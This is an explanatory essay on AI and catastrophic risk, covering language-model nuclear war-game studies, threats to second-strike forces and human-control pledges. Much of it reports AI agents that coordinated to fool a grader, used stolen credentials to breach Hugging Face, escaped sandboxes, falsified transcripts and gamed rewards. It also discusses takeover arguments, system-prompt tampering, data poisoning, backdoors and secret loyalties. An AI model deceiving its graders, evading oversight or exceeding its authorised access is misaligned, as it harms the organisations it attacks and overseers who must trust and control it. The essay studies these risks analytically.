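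Writers on military AI call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes. Prices recovered after an exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, but two hostile armies have no shared mechanism for pausing a fight. No flash war has happened, and one between conventional forces would become nuclear only if somebody ordered a launch. That person would be deciding quickly, based on a false account of how the fighting began.

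### War games with language models

Researchers can't test AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they have had language models make the decisions in imaginary ones. Rivera and colleagues simulated 14 days of relations between eight invented nations, with the same model playing all eight. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. They tested five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times.

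All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated during the simulations. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered a nuclear strike, and strikes made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7 per cent of actions by GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now well out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results by Xu and colleagues with 12 later models.

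*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

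In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on a battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, which in this game meant a large attack on the enemy's homeland. Three games reached all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
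| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. The mildest action that any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, so nuclear threats did not often work.

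GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A military that had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it fairly cautious. The deadline was the turn on which a defeat became final, so GPT-5.2 was under the pressure of losing a war, not of having only minutes to decide. Payne cautions that the scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways.

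A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the way Payne simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini was therefore the only model that chose all-out war, which it did once.

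The scoring deserves at least as much suspicion. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Refusing to concede was therefore a sensible way to play, and the rules may explain why no model backed down as much as the models' own tendencies do.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios, with no opponent to play against and no prize to win. It varied which real nuclear state was making the decision, asked for a single recommendation, and repeated each prompt five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

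This result differs from Payne's 95 per cent partly because he counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would include it. The length of the games therefore explains a good part of the difference, and the rules and the pressure from an opponent probably explain much of the rest.

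For an officer seeking advice, the inconsistency of the answers is more worrying. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the model might have answered differently.

Small changes to the instructions also matter. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Telling it to consider de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that.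 Wording can also make escalation more likely. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic strike as an option, DeepSeek chose nuclear threats or use 8.3 percentage points more often. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, points out that Payne's games were all in English, and found that some models recommend a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

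None of this shows how real commanders would behave. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that war games are meant to study human judgement, but a game played by language models provides data about the models. A human player brings professional experience and can explain afterwards what went wrong. A real commander may also be afraid, and has colleagues who can object. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

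There is some evidence that people would be more careful than language models. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues, which simulated a US–China crisis without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The realistic danger is that a leader will trust their advice too much. None of the experiments by Rivera, Payne, Jensen or Elbaum and their colleagues tested this, because none gave a model's advice to a human decision-maker.

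### Could AI remove the ability to retaliate?

A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This capability deters attack and also makes false alarms less dangerous. A government that is sure it could retaliate can wait to see whether reported missiles are real, while one that expects to lose its weapons has to decide whether to launch them before the missiles would arrive.

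States protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack mainly by hiding missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. An attacker could use AI to search satellite images for the trucks, combine the images with radar and intercepted signals, and learn where the crews tend to go. At sea, software might pick out a submarine's faint traces from background noise, and fleets of uncrewed vessels could carry many more sensors. Political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

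An attacker might also disable the command system instead of the weapons. A missile crew may not fire if it never receives an order or cannot tell whether an order is genuine. AI-assisted hacking could help with such an attack, although military planners have expected attacks on their communications since long before AI.

Even a nearly perfect first strike could leave the enemy able to retaliate. If a country has five submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all five is 59 per cent, and a single survivor may carry dozens of warheads. With 100 mobile launchers and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, about five would be left. These figures are invented and assume that each search succeeds or fails independently. A breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose them all, but the attacker would still have to locate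 every one at nearly the same moment and could not rehearse the attack on the real targets.

Concealment will improve too. AI can help a launcher's crew predict when satellites will pass, vary their movements and design decoys that fool image-recognition software. Seawater also hides submarines by blocking light and most radio waves, and software cannot recover signals that don't reach a sensor.

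These replies seem to me—

on balance—stronger than the argument they answer, at least for the large and varied arsenals of the United States and Russia. A small arsenal such as North Korea's is more exposed. Its owner might respond by planning to launch at the first warning, or by letting junior officers fire if they lose contact with the capital. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a few officers in a bunker could order retaliation if the leadership was dead. Such measures protect the second strike by making an unauthorised or mistaken launch easier.

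A government's fear of losing the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can do this damage even if the fear is mistaken, and the United States and Russia now have less information to correct it. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, ending each country's right to inspect the other's forces.

### Human control in practice

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear states except Israel and North Korea have now made some commitment of this kind.

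No binding international rule has followed. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which relies largely on the South China Morning Post, says that the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control in December 2025 without the support of any nuclear-armed state. Such resolutions are not binding. The article also describes talks between the United States, Russia and China around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but no finished agreement. Any agreement would be hard to verify because satellites cannot observe software as they can missile silos.

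The existing promises also cover only the decision to launch. A president could keep sole authority over that decision while AI systems interpreted the sensor data, assessed the enemy's intentions and drew up the list of options. This would comply with the 2024 statement, but the president could still receive false warnings or trust the AI too much. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is being integrated into these systems without adequate safeguards, and calls for every nuclear state to review how its systems could fail.

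Conventional forces have gone further. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders combine intelligence, identify targets and plan operations. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become available on GenAI.mil, a platform that OpenAI says serves about 3 million American military and civilian personnel. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence quoted in the Western Journal, argued that AI could reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties from American action in Afghanistan, which attributed about half of those it examined to misidentification.

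AI that improves conventional targeting could cause a nuclear crisis even if it had no control over nuclear weapons. Some radars, satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If AI recommended striking one of them because of its conventional role, the other side might take the strike as the start of an attempt to disable its nuclear forces.

### Which nuclear wars would be global catastrophes

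A single tactical nuclear weapon used against troops in a remote area might kill thousands of people. That could lead to something much worse, but it would not be a global catastrophe in itself. Most nuclear use in Payne's games was of this limited kind.

A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would be a global catastrophe under any reasonable definition. The explosions and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the breakdown of trade, medicine and government would harm even countries that no missile had hit.

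The cases in between are harder to judge, and depend largely on how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere. Enough of it could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Others doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found much less cooling. A regional war that began with a false alarm could therefore be a global catastrophe if Xia and colleagues are right, but if the sceptics are right it might remain a regional one with severe economic effects elsewhere.

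Even in the worst of these famine estimates, more than a billion people survive, and RAND's researchers found no plausible way for a nuclear war to kill everyone. The survivors might still never rebuild an industrial civilisation. Models of soot and harvests cannot predict whether they would, because that depends on how people organise themselves after the famine.

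## AI agents that act outside their orders

Most evidence about AI in nuclear crises comes from simulations, but AI agents have already acted outside their orders in real incidents. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, although neither company wanted them to. In the best-documented case, several hundred agents worked together for days, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

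### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI described the events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and gave a separate account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

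The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent had to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to obtain a secret code, the "flag". Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do. It relied instead on sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate the agents from the internet and one another.

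Many of the exercises were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents later discussed among themselves. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had enough computing budget to run for days, and they rarely gave up.

The sandboxes shared one service, an internal store where agents could get software. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise noticed traces of other agents in the store and left a request for help there. Others found it and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards on.

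The agents soon divided the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients passed parts of these on to others. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the other agents useful information. One agent tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, but went ahead after another wrote that the result would save hundreds.

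Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the exercises. They did not submit them right away because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would search their records for cheating. They spent days trying to fool this grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have got full marks by just submitting the flags.

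Some agents thought that Hugging Face might hold clues about the grader. On 10 July one of them found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the internet. The next day it found a way to extract files from the company's servers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack, and by the end about 700 had taken part. They ran their own code in Hugging Face's data-processing systems, downloaded four private collections of source code and gained administrator control over a cluster of its computers. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

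### What drove the agents

Words such as "wanted" and "believed" refer here to what the agents wrote in their chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify these notes for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts, but only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for answers. Studying the grader in order to deceive it would be more worrying than looking up answers, which is ordinary cheating, because people need to be able to supervise these systems.

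The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but none tried to alert a human. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, calling it manipulative. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The break-in is beyond reasonable doubt because Hugging Face detected it independently. The account of motives is weaker because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the falsifications that the investigators found were small trials. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. On LessWrong, one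 reader of the *Brief independent investigation* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack.

- **8 May:** During training, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed. It tried to break into the software store to reach the internet.
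- **26 May:** By now agents had used the store to get online. At about this time an OpenAI team saw them using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were passing messages. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** The store had crashed under the agents' traffic. Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the flaw they had used.
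- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet grasp that the agents had been communicating.

Clearing the store removed the old messages, but the research model's agents still had the habit of leaving them. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when its agents could use a message board and reach the internet through the store. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, the agents found a new way to leave messages in the store.

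On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Another alarm at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to discover the next day what had happened. By then the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research computing.

OpenAI blames its training as well as its sandbox. Reinforcement learning, one stage of that training, strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so an agent that cheats without being caught becomes more likely to cheat again. One agent that had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see found a way to read the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

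The company also says that its commercial safeguards would have flagged the attack. In preliminary experiments, its standard instructions and software cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 per cent. If outsiders can confirm this, it is reassuring about the public product, but less so about internal work, where a company may run its most capable model for months before any customer uses it, often without those safeguards.

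Safeguards on other companies' models hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack. The models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

### Other incidents

OpenAI had removed safeguards deliberately, but Anthropic's best-known incidents came from tests it had set up wrongly. In July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of them, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. When a faulty test connects an agent to the real internet, the agent may attack a real company while roughly following the test's instructions. That would still be instability, but it is weaker evidence of the agent's own tendencies than the Hugging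 Face attack is.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs by tampering with software that others would install. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The simulated attacks harmed nobody, but the newer model's higher rate is evidence against the hope that such behaviour will fade as models improve.

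The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites during the summer. Probing a site for weaknesses is less serious than breaking into it, but a government that noticed might be hard to convince that a rival state wasn't responsible.

METR had by then recorded 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face incident was therefore not isolated. The rate of such behaviour cannot be calculated from this count, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which agents behaved as intended.

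### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning of models it planned to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted hacking tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

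OpenAI's measures did not end the problem. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever software tools were involved. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

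OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides when that condition is met. It is unclear whether the paused training had resumed by December 2026. The pauses show that a leading company will give up some time and revenue after a frightening incident. However, they were voluntary, and a company that believed a rival was about to overtake it might not pause.

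### Christiano's warning

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was not speaking for OpenAI. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American army.

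His argument starts from the same training fault that OpenAI identified:

1. Training rewards models for high scores, including scores they get by cheating that nobody detects.
2. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better.
3. People who might discover the cheating and intervene are then an obstacle to a high score. A capable enough system would have reason to distract them or tamper with whatever they rely on.
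4. Such a system could take control of its company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, gaining strength at each stage.

El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that the OpenAI board member's central question is what would happen if the same kind of failure occurred in the AI systems of 2028. 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, summarises his view as being that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt. Its summary adds that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

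Those two things are most of what separates cheating in a test from a takeover. There is good evidence for the first step, including OpenAI's own records. The third step is a prediction. OpenAI found that the agents tried to deceive automated graders but found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents may have had no tendency to do so, or they may just not have expected a human to look. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

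Christiano's numbers depend on different conditions, and news reports often run them together.

| Estimate | What it refers to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | Given in September as a personal judgement |
| 15% | The same within three years | Given in September as a personal judgement |
| About 50% | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
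| About 33% | AI able to overthrow the government within a year | No slowdown |

The September figures come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which took them from the website Gizmodo. The last is a paraphrase by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), and concerns what AI could do rather than what it would do.

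Christiano hopes for much better than 50 per cent because he does not expect developers to go as fast as they can, but he thinks the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He also says that nobody can derive a number from a model or a comparable past event. He claimed that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies a lifetime risk of at least that size. This is compatible with a 15 per cent risk in three years if much of the danger comes later, but it does not follow from that figure.

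### A learned habit or a will of its own

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted "of their own volition". Their tactics came from training that had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets, a poor sandbox and no standard safeguards. The essay compares such tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits to find out how it fails.

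This explanation fits OpenAI's account of the causes and does not really contradict Christiano. His argument also begins with a system that is rewarded for cheating and keeps choosing whatever raises its score. It does not require the system to have a will of its own. The two sides disagree about how far that habit would extend in a more capable system.

The essay is less convincing when it says that every prominent incident came from a test explicitly designed to push models to their limits, since the May incident at OpenAI began with a spreadsheet. The comparison with prototype aircraft is also imperfect, because training can pass a rewarded bad habit on to later models, while a crash has no such effect on later aircraft. The comparison does support the point that engineers who find a fault in testing can often correct it before the public is exposed to it.

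### Steckler's obstacles to seizing military power

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gives her own view, based on her investigation, that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. She describes a future in which a swarm of rogue agents controls an AI company and its next models, and governments and armies come to depend on those models so completely that the agents can seize power by force.

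Jake Steckler, who commanded a company in the US Army, thinks that last step is much harder than it sounds. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he argues that AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight. It would also need to have takeover as a goal, and people would have to be careless enough to allow it.

Most existing weapons are out of AI agents' reach. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its military equipment, which is physically guarded and not connected to the internet. Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, says agents could have disabled virtually none of it even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

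Real drones are less independent than those in many takeover stories. Most drones in service today have a human pilot and use specialised AI, not a frontier model. Someone also has to switch on a small drone by hand or load a larger one onto a catapult.

Armed forces also cannot quickly replace their existing systems with machines that AI could control. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used floppy disks from the 1970s in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects rivalry with other countries to speed up change far less than people suppose.

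To build an arsenal, an AI system would need its own factories or enough people willing to make weapons for it, and the work would give everyone else time to notice. If it used threats or persuasion instead, it would have to sway leaders, and their soldiers would then have to obey an order to stand down. Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that a takeover is unlikely because it would have to overcome several together.

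In his second lecture, Christiano said he expects powerful AI to run manipulation campaigns, invent weapons and take over robots and other infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also sees a danger in holding back from AI while other countries use it, and that danger would give armies a reason to hand more control to AI.

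On the evidence so far, Steckler's argument is the stronger one for the next year or two. An army can't replace its equipment in that time, and a newly invented weapon still has to be manufactured. His argument is weaker over ten or twenty years, because armies do eventually modernise and AI would need only one of the possible routes to power to work. It also gives little reassurance about catastrophes that don't require conquest, such as an agent helping to release a pathogen. Steckler considers poorly controlled AI in military use a large-scale threat already, and he wants safety advocates to concentrate on that.

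### How far these events were from a global catastrophe

Christiano told reporters in October that incidents of this kind had so far caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. These incidents differ from a catastrophe in four ways.

The agents' aim was narrow: to get a pass mark, which did not require anyone to die. A system might still kill people as a side effect of pursuing a harmless goal, but only if it affected something many lives depended on.

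The agents also had no access to weapons. Hugging Face stores models, data and code, so an intruder there cannot fire a missile or grow a virus. The same hacking skill would be far more dangerous inside a power company or a military network, although much military equipment is not on any network an agent could reach.

The agents could not keep running for long without OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process had ended their runs, and the attack faded. But a week later, agents running on a different unreleased model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. An agent that copied its weights to computers elsewhere would be much harder to get rid of, but it would still need suitable chips.

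Finally, people could shut the system down. OpenAI began ending the tests within a day of the alarm on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of models. On 29 July, however, it found one more version still running. OpenAI controlled the chips, and it lost some research time by stopping. A company or an army that relied on such agents for its daily work would lose much more by switching them off, and might hesitate longer.

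## Tampered models and hidden loyalties

Nobody had tampered with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI could stop them once its staff understood what was happening. A secretly altered system is harder to deal with because the people running it see no reason to switch it off.

The simplest way to alter an AI system is to change its instructions. Companies give a chatbot a system prompt, text that the model reads before each conversation and that sets its manner and rules. Anyone who can edit that text can change the model's behavior almost at once, without training. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, takes longer. Outsiders can try it because developers gather much of that data from the public web. People inside the company can go further and train a secret loyalty into the model. A thief who copies the model's weights can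 also retrain the copy and pass it off as the original.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think foreign states are the most likely attackers. States have money, hacking tools and a record of sabotaging industrial equipment, though they risk retaliation if the victim identifies them. Employees are the next most likely, and a foreign intelligence service may recruit one. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Terrorists might also try, but probably only by crudely poisoning public data. Ordinary criminals have less incentive because they can make more money from ransomware. These rankings are judgements because there are too few known cases to count.

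### The changes to Grok

The best-known public case is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users on his social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that early that morning someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

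On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update was live for 16 hours and contained outdated instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to fear causing offence. Grok then echoed extremist views from other users. By this account the model itself had not changed and nobody had acted without permission, so the July episode was the company's own mistake rather than corruption like the May change.

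The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), xAI called the behavior unintended and said it had emerged from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

The May incident shows that a few lines of text can change a chatbot's answers on a network with hundreds of millions of users, and that someone could make such a change at a leading company without approval. It is weak evidence for subtler tampering. Users noticed within hours because the answers were public and bizarre, and Grok could do little except write posts. A more careful instruction, given to a system that summarises intelligence for a few officials, might go unnoticed for much longer. The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth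 up to 200 million dollars six days after the "MechaHitler" posts.

### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. The attack would then become impractical as models grow, because larger models learn from more text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, a kind of dormant behaviour called a backdoor.

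Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training text did not create a working backdoor, but adding 250 did in models of every size tested, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

This shows that size does not protect a model, at least up to 13 billion weights. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion, about fifty times as many, and Souly and colleagues did not test a model that large. Making a model produce gibberish is also very different from making it carry out useful sabotage. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An outsider also can't be sure that the planted documents will get past the developer's filters, and Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray". They do report one real-world success.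 In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get round the model's safeguards.

An attacker with access to fine-tuning data could target a model's behavior more precisely. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, so an attacker could poison it through a supplier, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning through the web. In 2024 Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiments showed that a backdoor can survive the safety training meant to remove it.

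### Narrow training with wide effects

People who tamper with a model may not get the behaviour they wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. None of the examples mentioned politics or ethics. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. This wider effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The effect of the training evidently depended on the apparent intent behind the code as well as on the code itself.

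*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. It also reports that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could partly predict which answers would go wrong.

An attempt to give a model a narrow hidden loyalty can accidentally produce a broader one, which is mostly a nuisance for a saboteur. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of an attacker who tries to make Claude subtly favour North Korea and ends up with a model that supports dictators everywhere, which people would soon notice. The same accident could be dangerous if the model already controlled something important, since a spy who wanted one small flaw might produce a system that misbehaves in ways nobody planned. The essay argues that this problem probably won't stop attackers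 for long, because planted loyalties have mostly stayed narrow in experiments.

### Loyalties planted for an experiment

A simple backdoor ties one trigger to one response. A secret loyalty can be that narrow, or so broad that the model checks every conversation for a chance to help whoever it secretly serves and decides how to do it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that secrecy matters because customers and journalists can object to a loyalty that a company admits.

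In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to serve one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of similar conversations about other politicians. A less carefully trained version also favoured other politicians, especially those from a similar camp, in between 13 and 19 per cent of tests.

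The researchers then audited the models by questioning them in five set ways. They never found the loyalty when they knew only that models can have one, and knowing what triggered it did not help. When they used the politician's name, they found the loyalty in at most five of 30 attempts (17 per cent). An automated auditor that invents its own conversations could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

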